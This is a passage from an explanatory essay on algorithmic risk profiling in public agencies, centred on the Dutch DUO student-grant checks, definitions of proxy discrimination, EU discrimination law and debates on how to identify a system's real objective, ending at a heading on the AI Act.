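The request partly explains the failures without guidance. The child-welfare task was to predict whether a child would be "re-referred", and code that predicts the recorded outcome meets that request literally. The newer models often identified the problem anyway. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the effect of past decisions but the code did not correct for it. Most of those responses warned that the predictions did not represent risk without intervention, but an analyst who read only the code would miss the warning.

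The study doesn't show whether a language model would have avoided Optum's mistake. In the health care task, Zhang and Coston set cost as the outcome and tested only whether the code accounted for earlier enrollment in the program, so a response could count as fully correct and still predict cost instead of health needs.

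## Dutch student grant checks and the definitions of proxy discrimination

The Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students register at another address to get the money while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. Unlike the Dutch childcare benefits model, which used citizenship directly, the profile did not use race, nationality or country of birth. But DUO still checked students with a non-European migration background far more often than others. Whether this was "proxy discrimination" depends on how the term is defined.

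### The risk profile

The profile was a fixed table of points, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce in full. It was not a trained model. The formula was

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points the closer they lived to their parents and the younger they were. The adjustment could add as many as 30 points for certain mismatches in the records of a student's age. The table shows the scores of a 19- or 20-year-old with no adjustment.

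| Distance from parents' address | Lower vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 132 | 110 | 88 |
| Up to 1 km | 114 | 95 | 76 |
| 2–5 km | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 65 | 52 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 25 | 20 |

A score of 60 or more meant high risk. If DUO did not know where the parents lived, the student scored zero and went into a separate "unknown" category.

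DUO staff, not the score, decided who got a visit. They went through a list for each region, starting with the highest scores, and picked students by hand according to work instructions. Outside inspectors then visited the address. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

### What the audits found

In June 2023, journalists reported that some lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes over these checks, and that 367 of those students had a migration background. The education minister stopped the use of the profile, and DUO commissioned an audit from the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The first audit report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found no sign that DUO had examined whether the profile affected some groups more than others. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO had checked only whether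 the profile discriminated directly.

DUO does not record students' migration backgrounds, so the auditors could not at first measure the disparity. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied totals for groups of students, which the auditors analysed in a second report, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Students count as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. The table follows the students who held the grant in February 2014.

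| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| DUO concluded that they had misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |

(Other figures in the audit put the number of students selected at 3,180, perhaps because some visits never took place.)

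Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch descent to get a high-risk score, but 6.2 times as likely to get a visit. Much of the disparity therefore arose after the profile had assigned the scores. Of the high-risk students whom staff picked for a check, 74% had a non-European background. Starting with the highest scores may explain some of this. But even among lower vocational students who lived within a kilometre of their parents, whose scores were close to the top, only 57.5% had a non-European background, so staff probably relied on other information related to students' backgrounds.

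Their instructions point to some possibilities. Staff considered how many people lived at an address relative to its floor area and whether the student had registered with relatives, and they left out student houses. They also considered distance from the parents, which the score already included. Students with the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average.

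Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice among individual officials, though it did not investigate how the disparity in the manual step arose. However, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, a separate report by the consultancy PwC states that it was already known in 2010 that DUO staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits.

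In 2019, 48% of the students with a non-European background who had a risk score were high risk, against 34% of everyone else with a score. Among all students, including those without a score, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch descent to get a high-risk score, but about four in ten of them had no score because DUO did not know where their parents lived. Staff still picked students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch descent.

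### Whether the checks found real misuse

DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the checks it selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample that year. The selection process was therefore much better than chance at finding what DUO counted as misuse, but we can't tell from this comparison how much the profile contributed and how much the staff did.

Algorithm Audit says that DUO found so much misuse among students with a non-European background largely because it checked them so often. Its figures suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation, because DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to these students and about 17% of its visits to everyone else. Extra visits would increase the number of findings, but not the share of visits that lead to one. Misuse may have been more common among the students whom staff picked from this group, or officials may have been quicker to conclude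 that these students had broken the rules. Erasmus Magazine reports that students won one in four of the court cases over reclaimed grants, so some of DUO's conclusions were wrong.

Random samples could in principle settle the matter, but DUO's two samples, from 2014 and 2017, covered only 680 students and found about 25 cases of misuse. Algorithm Audit judged these numbers too small to compare students by background.

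The samples allowed a rough test of the profile's criteria. Age was not significantly related to misuse, and type of education was significantly related to it in 2014 but not in 2017. Distance was related to misuse in both years, though only in some of the profile's categories. The Dutch data protection authority later found, according to DataGuidance, that DUO had based the criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

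On 1 March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, and the head of DUO apologised for indirect discrimination. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports Dijkgraaf's explanation that DUO had not used background as a criterion but had selected students by characteristics more common among people with a migration background. According to a timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, a Dutch court ruled in October that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and in November the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

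### Revealing a trait and affecting a score

"Indirect discrimination" is a legal category, and computer scientists have tried to define more precisely what it means for a system to discriminate by proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares their definitions and breaks them down into seven relationships between a proxy, a sensitive trait and a prediction. The two most basic are capacity (how well the proxy reveals the trait) and use (whether the proxy affects the prediction). For example, postcodes may reveal ethnicity well, but a model that ignores postcodes doesn't use them as a proxy.

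| Relationship | What it would mean at DUO | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The criteria reveal migration background | Yes, to a degree |
| Use | The criteria change the score | Yes |
| Trait unused | The profile leaves out background itself | Yes |
| Impact | Scores differ by background | Yes |
| Consequential use | Using the criteria causes that difference | Yes, because the score depends on almost nothing else |
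| Substitution | DUO used the criteria because it was not using background | No clear evidence |
| Capacity-induced use | DUO used the criteria because they reveal background | Unclear |

Tschantz doesn't require all seven. The term becomes more apt as more of them hold and as they hold more strongly. DUO's profile clearly meets five, so calling it proxy discrimination in this loose sense is reasonable.

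Capacity and use are not enough to show that an input harmed anyone. DUO's age criterion had both, since students aged 25 or over were much more likely to have a non-European background. But the profile gave older students fewer points. This lowered the scores of students with a non-European background on average, though not enough to cancel out the effects of education and distance.

Tschantz sets out a stricter definition of capacity from Datta and colleagues, in which a perfect proxy must predict the trait and the trait must also predict the proxy. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room someone uses is a perfect proxy for their sex. Their locker number also reveals their sex, but it isn't a perfect proxy because their sex doesn't reveal which locker they use. A model could still work out the room from the number, and Datta and colleagues would call that intermediate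 result the proxy. They therefore look inside a model for any part, including a combination of inputs, that is closely associated with the trait and influences the output. An auditor tests for influence by changing the value of that part, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Yeom and colleagues apply the same idea to linear regression, where a part can be any weighted combination of the model's terms.

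An auditor has to decide how much association and how much influence to look for. At DUO, an auditor who insisted on a strong association with background might flag only education, while one who insisted on a strong influence on the score might flag only distance. In 2014, 63% of lower vocational students had a non-European background, compared with 13% of university students. The share varied less with distance, from a little over 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents to 11% among those more than 50 km away. But distance could change a 19-year-old's score by a factor of 5.5, and education by a factor of only 1.5.

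These tests need data on the trait. Holstege and colleagues tried to avoid that need with a tool that sorts people into clusters. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk scores vary most, grouping students by education, age and distance. It sets aside a fifth of the data to check the differences between the resulting clusters. For 2014 the tool produced three clusters, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students were high risk. Group totals from Statistics Netherlands suggested that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters had a non-European background.

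The match is useful, but the clusters alone would not have revealed it. The tool grouped students by the same three criteria that determine the score, so it would probably have found clusters with different scores even if those criteria were unrelated to migration. Holstege and colleagues accordingly describe the tool as a starting point for experts to investigate.

### Why an input is useful

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (2019) define proxy discrimination more narrowly. As Tschantz explains it, a neutral practice counts only if it is useful to whoever adopts it at least partly because it affects a protected group differently. In a predictive model, the input must help predict the outcome at least partly because it correlates with the protected trait.

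Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, illustrate the distinction with two examples. Suppose an insurer notices that members of a support group for Huntington's disease have higher medical costs. Membership predicts costs because it reveals a genetic mutation, so using membership as a predictor would be proxy discrimination. Suppose instead that an employer's software favours applicants with a large vocabulary. If education enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, the software will disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary is useful because it reveals education, and the link with religion is a side effect. Prince and Schwarcz would call this a more general kind of indirect discrimination.

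Distance from parents seems closer to the vocabulary example. A student who registers at an aunt's flat around the corner can easily keep living at home, whatever their background, while one who registers 100 km away and attends classes there probably can't. This gives DUO a reason unrelated to migration for looking at distance, and the random samples support that reason to some extent.

The case for the education criterion is weaker, because the samples did not consistently link education to misuse. If DUO's "experience" came from earlier home visits, and staff had picked vocational students with foreign surnames for those visits, selective labels could have made misuse look concentrated among such students. Some of the education criterion's apparent usefulness would then come from migration background, and the criterion would meet Prince and Schwarcz's definition. This is only a hypothesis,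 because many of the documents from when DUO designed the profile no longer exist.

### Separating the two roles of an input

An input can help a prediction both in its own right and by revealing a trait. A formula can separate these two roles. Write *x* for the input, *d* for the trait and *Y* for the outcome. A model that sees only *x* makes the prediction

E[Y | x] = Σ_d E[Y | x, d] P(d | x)

That is, it averages the outcome over the possible values of the trait, weighting each value by how common it is among people with input *x*. The term P(d | x) is where the model in effect infers the trait from the input. The alternative replaces it with how common the trait is among everyone:

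Σ_d E[Y | x, d] P(d)

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 students have a migration background, and misuse is found among 8% of them and 3% of the others. These figures are invented, and no audit has established such a difference. One model uses only a student's distance from their parents' address ("near" or "far"), and another uses only education.

| Input | Misuse, Dutch descent | Misuse, migration background | Share with a migration background | Ordinary prediction | Prediction without inferring background |
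|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10% | 12% | 50% | 11% | 10.4% |
| Far | 2% | 4% | 12.5% | 2.25% | 2.4% |
| Vocational | 3% | 8% | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| University | 3% | 8% | 10% | 3.5% | 4% |

For a student who lives near their parents, the ordinary prediction is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 12%, or 11%. The alternative weights the same two rates by the makeup of all students, 20% of whom have a migration background, which gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 12%, or 10.4%. The difference between near and far shrinks only from 8.75 percentage points to 8, so distance is useful mostly in its own right. For education, the difference falls from 2.5 points to zero. Vocational students are no more likely to misuse the grant than university students of the same background, so the second model's predictions differ by education only because more vocational students have a migration background.

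The alternative formula removes the inference about migration background, but leaves the disparity in checks that comes from where students live. Whichever formula DUO used, if it checked the 2,000 students with the highest scores from the distance model, it would check everyone who lives near their parents. That group includes half of the students with a migration background and one in eight of the others.

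It also requires data on the trait. A developer who knows only how far students live from their parents and whether they misused the grant can calculate that 11% of those living near their parents misused it. That figure would also be 11% if, among these students, 2% of those of Dutch descent and 20% of the others misused the grant, but the alternative prediction would then be 5.6% instead of 10.4%. To choose between the two predictions, the developer must know the background of the students in the training data. Once the developer has calculated the predictions, DUO could score new students without knowing their background.

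European privacy law restricts the collection of such data. Holstege and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may allow it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but that it is unclear how this exception fits with the privacy rules. Even with the data, the formula would inherit any errors in the recorded outcomes. If officials wrongly accused students with a migration background more often, the formula would spread some of the effect of those accusations across everyone's scores.

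Tschantz describes a related test, in which an auditor trains the model once without the trait and once with it. If the model relies less on an input when the trait is included, the input was probably standing in for the trait. In the invented example, a simple regression would give education a weight of 2.5 points when background is left out and zero when it is included. The test can mislead when two inputs are interchangeable, because ridge regression, a common method, may split the weight equally between them, so either one could look like a proxy for the other.

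### Direct or indirect discrimination

European law treats discrimination as direct if someone is treated worse on grounds of a protected trait, and as indirect if a neutral rule puts people with that trait at a particular disadvantage. An agency can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it had a legitimate aim and that its methods were appropriate and necessary, but it generally cannot justify direct discrimination, however accurate its predictions are. In the *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice did not allow insurers to set premiums by gender, even though gender helps to predict claims.

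Most researchers have treated discrimination by algorithms as indirect. Weerts and colleagues argue that it can be direct if a model uses a proxy that is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. The Court of Justice has already taken this view of some human decisions. For example, it ruled that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for algorithms, based on Tschantz's ideas of capacity and use. The proxy must be inextricably linked to the trait, and it must have significantly influenced the worse treatment.

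Courts differ on how close the link between a criterion and a protected trait must be. British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave people free entry to a swimming pool once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule discriminated directly because only men could lose out from the difference, even though it did not affect men over 65. The Court of Justice has been less strict. It found that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could discriminate directly because some religions require head coverings, even though such a ban also affects people who wear large political badges.

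Weerts and colleagues think the cases are best read as requiring more than a statistical link between a criterion and a protected trait. The claimant should be able to say that the criterion would not have applied to them but for the trait, as a pregnant woman could say of her sex. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has stated this requirement explicitly.

They also show how a standard measure of association can miss a close proxy. In a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, the category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men, so these two categories reveal a person's sex almost perfectly. But family relationship as a whole scores only 0.271 on a measure of association with sex that runs from 0 to 1, because categories such as "own child" reveal much less. An auditor should therefore check individual categories as well as the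 overall score.

DUO's profile would probably not meet the test for direct discrimination. More than a third of lower vocational students had a Dutch or other European background, and the profile raised their scores too. It is also hard to argue that any particular student would have taken a different course, or lived further from home, if their parents had been born in another country. The Court of Justice has also held that a person's country of birth cannot by itself establish their ethnic origin.

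If the discrimination was indirect, DUO's problem was that it lacked a justification. Checking that people qualify for a grant is a legitimate aim, but DUO had little evidence that using education or age as criteria helped to achieve it. DUO might have been able to defend a profile that used only distance. Algorithm Audit considers distance a supportable criterion if DUO defines the categories more precisely and doesn't apply distance again in the manual step.

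Direct discrimination also covers decisions in which a protected trait influenced the decision-maker, consciously or not. If staff manually selected students because of foreign-sounding surnames, as PwC's report indicates they did around 2010, those students would have a much stronger claim of direct discrimination over that selection than over the profile.

There are reasons to keep most proxies in the indirect category. Weerts and colleagues concede that looking at a system's effects avoids having to trace what causes each prediction inside a complex model. Some philosophers and social scientists object to asking how an organisation would have treated someone but for their race, because race shapes so much of a person's life that changing it alone makes little sense. A combination of inputs can also be a close proxy even if none of them is close individually. For example, attendance at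 a school that used to admit only boys reveals a graduate's sex only if they are old enough to have attended before it became mixed. Courts haven't said how complicated a combination they would accept.

On the other hand, allowing a justification can make it too easy for an organisation to keep a harmful system. Tschantz cites several American scholars who expect employers to meet the equivalent defence in US law, "business necessity", just by showing that their model predicts something relevant to the job. Treating the use of a proxy as direct discrimination would remove that defence, but only for the few proxies close enough to a protected characteristic to qualify.

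Discrimination law may overlook other traits that matter. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that DUO discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. The higher scores for vocational students are relevant to that claim, regardless of where their parents were born.

### Almost every input is a proxy for something

Tschantz's main objection to defining proxy discrimination precisely is that nearly every interesting input correlates at least slightly with race, sex or another sensitive trait. Many training methods also give some weight to every input that helps with prediction. An auditor who looks hard enough could therefore accuse almost any model of using a proxy. Whether an input counts as a proxy may even depend on the area examined, since it could be unrelated to race across a state but closely related to it in the state's largest city.

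Requiring a strong correlation doesn't solve the problem. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a proxy for race, because the variant causes the disease. Tschantz concludes that researchers who try to define and eliminate proxy discrimination will either adopt an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification. He would keep the term for a group of related concerns, but doesn't think the term alone is enough to decide which inputs to ban.

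This is a good argument against banning every proxy, but an auditor can still measure how much of an input's usefulness comes from a trait. In the invented example, inferring migration background accounts for less than a tenth of the effect of distance on the prediction, and for all of the effect of education. Those results would justify treating the two criteria differently, although both correlate with migration background. To get real figures for DUO, researchers would need a random sample much larger than 680 students, and each student's migration background.

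## What the cases share, and whether design, outcomes or incentives define an objective

In each of the seven cases, the system's behavior differed from the purpose its operator stated. The table shows where the main difference arose.

| Case | Where the gap mainly arose | Trait affected | Evidence that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax credit audits | Target: overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax | Race | Random audits, with race estimated from names and addresses |
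| Dutch childcare benefits | Inputs (citizenship and income) and consequences (full repayment for small errors) | Nationality, foreign descent, low income | A privacy regulator's inspection and a comparison by descent |
| Robodebt | Target (averaged income in place of fortnightly pay) and performance measure (savings and completed reviews) | Irregular work | Officials' emails and a public inquiry |
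| British benefit advances | Performance measure: every refusal after a referral counts as fraud | Age, nationality | The department's own referral figures |
| French family benefits | Target: large, lasting overpayments but no underpayments | Low and changeable income | Published code and random checks |
| US care management | Target: medical costs instead of health needs | Race | Health records of patients with equal scores |
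| Dutch student grants | Selection rule: staff picked students by hand from a ranked list | Migration background | Totals for each stage from the national statistics office |

None of the seven systems used race as an input, and only the Dutch childcare model clearly used nationality. An operator can therefore truthfully deny using a trait while its staff check one group several times as often as another. Random checks were the most useful evidence for distinguishing between explanations, but nobody had them for the Dutch childcare model.

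A selection rule can also widen a gap between groups even when officials treat everyone with the same score alike. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances of selection can grow without limit as places become scarce. Suppose an office sorts 1,000 people into two bands. The upper band contains 60 members of a minority and 40 other people, and the lower band contains 140 and 760. With 550 checks, officers check the whole upper band and half of the lower one, which covers 65% of the minority and 52.5% of everyone else. With 100 checks, they cover 30% and 5%. The ratio rises from 1.2 to 6, although nobody's score has changed. Splitting the 100 checks equally between the bands would lower the ratio to 2.4.

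Moon and Guha write about scarce help, such as housing for homeless people, but the same arithmetic applies to audits. It matters for these cases because several of the systems select very few people. The IRS, for example, audits fewer than 1.5% of credit claimants, so a staffing cut could change the racial gap even if the agency kept the same target and model.

### A wrong target and a disputed one

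The American care model and the American tax audits went wrong in different ways, although the table shows that both have a gap in the target that affects Black people. The difference becomes clear if one imagines that each system predicted its target perfectly.

Perfect predictions of cost would give the hospital a flawless list of expensive patients. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so it needed a better target rather than more accurate predictions. Choosing cost was a mistake by the hospital's own standards, and measuring patients' health was enough to show this.

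With perfect prediction, the IRS would find the largest overclaimed credits, as someone worried about billions of dollars in improper payments would want, but it would still audit Black claimants at a higher rate than others. No measurement can settle whether the agency should care more about a dollar of overclaimed credit than a dollar of hidden income. Similarly, the French benefits fund has reasons for leaving underpayments out of its target that a critic can understand and still reject.

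Whether a target is a mistaken proxy or a disputed policy can depend on which stated purpose one holds the operator to. If the IRS's purpose is to find unpaid tax of every kind, overclaimed credits are a poor proxy for it. If a hospital openly ran its program to save money, predicting costs would be closer to a disputed policy than a mistake, though avoidable costs would still be a better target.

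Robodebt doesn't fit either description. Averaged income was a bad stand-in for fortnightly pay, but colleagues and lawyers had told officials this before the scheme began. The government also wasn't free to choose averaging as a policy, since the law required earnings to be assessed by the fortnight.

### What the designers intended

Much of the recent argument about how to identify a system's purpose concerns a phrase coined by the British management consultant Stafford Beer, "the purpose of a system is what ..." (POSIWID). The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the phrase in 2025 and then answered his critics. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025) defends the ordinary view that a purpose is the goal people are trying to achieve.

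His best argument is that goals predict behaviour. For example, a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would eventually accept a cheap and easy way to cure more, and would refuse a way to keep its cure rate from rising above two-thirds. The goal "cure as many patients as possible" predicts both responses, while "cure two-thirds" predicts neither.

An outsider's main evidence of what designers intended is what they wrote down. These documents are also useful because they exist before anyone is harmed. A reader who knew that the care model predicted next year's costs could have asked at once whether equally ill people cost the same. The French fund's published code and notes show that underpayments don't count towards the target, which would be hard to learn by watching whom inspectors visit.

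In these cases, the technical details were better evidence of the objective than the statements of purpose. Robodebt's Cabinet proposal misdescribed how the department would assess income, but the number of reviews planned in the same document revealed how the scheme would really work.

Sometimes the documents are missing or cover too little. The IRS division responsible for most credit audits had no established objectives for selecting them, and the points table for Dutch student grants doesn't cover how staff picked people by hand.

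Designers may also disagree. Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, points out that an institution's founders, leaders and staff can want different things, and that an average of their goals may be one that nobody holds. In early 2015, Robodebt's designers had no single intention, because one of the two Australian departments involved wanted thescheme to comply with the legislation, while officials in the other wanted to reach a savings figure.

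### What the system does

Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisations. In the lecture *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called his phrase a plain fact and a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions. His point was fairly modest. His 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* describes a car company that was slow to get parts to garages. The company may have wanted to tie up less money in stock, but to Beer, waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. According to an article in Quality Digest, observers decide which parts make up a system and what its purpose is.

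Others use the phrase to make a stronger claim, inferring a system's design from its results. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are exactly what it was designed to produce.

The outcome view has two strengths. First, outsiders can often observe outcomes even when the operator keeps its methods secret. Researchers inside and outside the government measured the racial gap in IRS audits, though the public still cannot see most details of how the agency selects returns. Second, people who know about an outcome and let it continue have in some sense accepted it. One of Alexander's readers illustrated this with a joke about a man whose outdoor cats keep getting eaten by coyotes. He replaces each one from the animal shelter, so in effect he is feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

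Alexander objects that a system does many things, and people who use the phrase tend to pick the effect they like least. New York's buses carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, but their purpose is only to carry passengers. He also thinks the phrase pushes people from a balanced view of institutions towards a paranoid one. By his count, its defenders gave it nine different meanings, so he thinks people should state the meaning they intend directly.

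The American audits support his objection. The agency's pursuit of overclaimed credits explains which returns it picked much better than an aim of producing a racial gap would. The gap was a persistent outcome of that pursuit, and calling it the purpose of the audits would be misleading.

Reddy replies that outcomes do reveal a purpose when they result from how an institution is set up rather than from the difficulty of its task. A stalemate against a powerful enemy doesn't show that an army wants one, but a civil service that rewards caution can't plausibly claim that its purpose is rapid change. Although telling these causes apart usually takes judgment, the American simulations test for them directly. Most of the simulated racial gap remained when the researchers ranked claimants by the true size of their overclaims. That part of the gap therefore came from the system's target and not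 from the difficulty of prediction, though this doesn't mean that anyone wanted it.

Leah Libresco Sargeant, another of Alexander's readers, suggested asking whether the operator would happily switch to a system that did the same good without the harm. Optum, the company behind the care model, passes this test reasonably well. It worked with the researchers on a new target that removed most of the bias. Human Services, which ran Robodebt, fails because it kept using averages after tribunal members had ruled against the practice.

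Alexander likes the test but doubts that "the system" can be said to want to switch when the people in it disagree. He imagines a charity whose board would happily cut the chief executive's pay, while the chief executive would not. In January 2015, different departments would likewise have given different answers about Robodebt.

The outcome view also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The Dutch childcare model alone only sent applications to staff for a manual check. When the system includes the rule on full repayment, being selected for that check could ruin a family over a missing signature. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the one that includes the repayment rule explains the damage.

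### What the institution rewards

A former Google and Meta employee proposed a compromise in *the purpose of a system is what it rewards*, a 2025 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. Meta's stated mission was to connect people, but the former employee recalls that it judged staff on getting users to spend more time on their screens and click on advertisements. Google Search, by the same account, did reward people mainly for making search useful. On this view, side effects are not purposes because the system does not reward them. For example, shooting innocent people is not a purpose of police departments, because no department promotes officers for it.

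The argument for looking at rewards is that outsiders can often find out what they are, and managers can change them. Rewards also help predict what staff will overlook. Robodebt's managers measured success by two figures, and a false debt improved both, which helps explain why they failed to act on the errors their staff reported. If British managers rely on a figure that counts every refusal after a referral as fraud, they have little reason to look for wrongful refusals.

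A reader of the essay objected that an organisation can have a sincere purpose and a badly designed reward. The author replied that it is fine to reward an intermediate goal, such as raising money, provided the organisation also rewards the higher goal or tracks the obvious ways of reaching the intermediate goal without advancing the higher one. Robodebt had no such safeguard, since none of the figures its managers reported measured whether a debt was correct. The IRS has one in its no-change rate, but unanswered letters can improve that rate as well as the figures it is supposed to check.

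In other cases rewards explain less. The American hospital's contracts gave it a reason to save money, which would suggest a model that predicted avoidable costs, but the hospital used one that predicted total costs. The Dutch childcare fraud programme had to pay for itself, yet its model did not predict the amount of money at stake. Convenience, habit or the available data may explain such choices better than rewards do.

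Nor do rewards fully explain why officials kept Robodebt going once it was clear that the savings would fall short.

Design, incentives and outcomes are each insufficient on their own to define a system's objective. Technical documents record what a model computes, incentives help predict how managers will adjust it, and outcomes show who bears the results. Calling a quantity the effective objective means claiming that the operator would follow it even if other candidate quantities would select different people. Testing that claim requires cases where the quantities select different people.

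### When two objectives pick the same people

Suppose a town has school grants for two families, and four apply.

| Family | Monthly income | Extra school days a year with a grant |
|---|---|---|
| P | £600 | 20 |
| Q | £800 | 15 |
| R | £1,400 | 6 |
| S | £2,000 | 4 |

The town gives the grants to P and Q. It may want to help the poorest families or to raise attendance the most. An observer couldn't tell which, even from the town's full ranking, because both aims put the families in the order P, Q, R, S.

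Nor does the choice prove that the town cares more about poor families. If it cares only about attendance, and gives each family's school days a weight *w*, then choosing Q over R implies

15 × w(Q) > 6 × w(R)

The town would still choose Q as long as it gave a school day for R's children less than 2.5 times the weight of one for Q's.

Now suppose that two more families apply. T has an income of £700, but its children rarely miss school, so a grant would add only 2 days. U has an income of £1,500 and would gain 18 days. A town that puts the poorest first would choose P and T, while one that wants the largest gain would choose P and U. An auditor can therefore distinguish these aims by looking at how the town chooses between a poor family that would gain little and a better-off family that would gain a lot. If the town chooses T over U and cares only about attendance, it must value T's school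 days at least nine times as highly as U's, which is strange enough to suggest that it has another aim. If no such families apply, an auditor with access to the scoring software could enter invented ones.

### Inferring values from a real program

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. They tested it on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began paying cash to poor rural households in 1997 on condition that children attended school or the family saw a doctor regularly. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as family structure, occupation and housing materials.

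The program started with an experiment. Of 506 villages, 320 chosen at random joined in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. Comparing the two groups let the researchers estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then looked for the values that would best explain the official ranking of 7,767 households with children, assuming that each household's place depended on

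ΔS = w × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + b₃Δv₃ + a)

plus random error. Here each Δv is the household's estimated gain in one of the three outcomes, and each *b* is the value that the policy places on that outcome. The value of paying the household regardless of any gain is *a*. The welfare weight *w* is how much the policy favours that kind of household, given the same gains.

The method depends on comparing households like families T and U, which the policy should value equally but which would gain different amounts. If every characteristic that affects a household's gains could also affect its welfare weight, the weights alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much it gains but not its welfare weight. This assumption seems reasonable here, but the data can't prove it.

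The table converts their results into weights relative to an otherwise similar household.

| Characteristic | Weight if gains are ignored | Weight after allowing for gains |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One more household member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Indigenous households gained the most from the money, particularly in consumption. Once the method accounts for this, their implied weight falls slightly below that of other households, although the ranking alone seems to show a strong preference for them. The weights for income, household size and education change much less.

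The finding that indigenous households have a lower weight is fragile. In an earlier version of the work, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, their weight was 11.7% below that of other households. In the 2025 paper, the estimate becomes positive when consumption is measured in pesos instead of logarithms, or when the analysis uses only each household's eligibility instead of its full ranking. The second change is more worrying, because outsiders often know only whom an agency selected. The finding that the ranking alone exaggerates how much the policy favours indigenous households is more secure, because it holds in all of these versions.

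Health and schooling together account for less than 1% of the program's implied value, although official documents emphasised both. About 55% comes from making the payment and 45% from higher consumption. The low share for health and schooling does not necessarily show a gap between the stated purpose and the effective objective. Parents decide how to spend the money, and in that situation the method measures only how far the policy values an outcome differently from the parents. A government that cared about children's health and trusted parents to look after it would be expected to show a weight near zero. The estimates for health and schooling are also imprecise.

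Björkegren and colleagues say they recover values "consistent with" the ranking, which may not be what policymakers believed. Officials may have had different expectations about who would gain. If an analyst leaves race out of the possible preferences, a racially biased policy may look like one that favours a certain income level. In this program, the score came from a formula that statisticians had fitted to reproduce a classification of households by income. Its designers may never have considered the weights in the table.

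The method can also start from a chosen objective and work out which households the program would have prioritised. If schooling had been the only objective, the program would have favoured richer and smaller households, and children would have missed an estimated 0.146 days of school a month instead of 0.169. If consumption had been the only objective, the program would have given indigenous households much higher priority than it did. Officials could use such comparisons to choose between objectives before paying anyone.

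Few of the seven cases have the data for this kind of analysis, because researchers would need to know what selection would achieve for each person, including those the system passed over. For the care model, that means knowing how much the program would improve each patient's health, which the hospital's records alone don't show. The American tax audits come closest, because the random audits show what examiners would find on all kinds of returns. Family T corresponds to returns with a large overclaimed credit but little other unpaid tax, and family U to returns with a lot of hidden income but only a small overclaim. Because such returns exist, comparing the two predictions with the IRS's actual audits revealed more about what the agency was pursuing than the racial gap did.

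## What operators must disclose and how to word the description

The researchers could compare their predictions with the IRS's actual audits because the IRS gave them its records. Most people who want to describe a system depend on what its operator publishes, and the law requires operators to publish much less than one might expect.

### What the AI Act asks for

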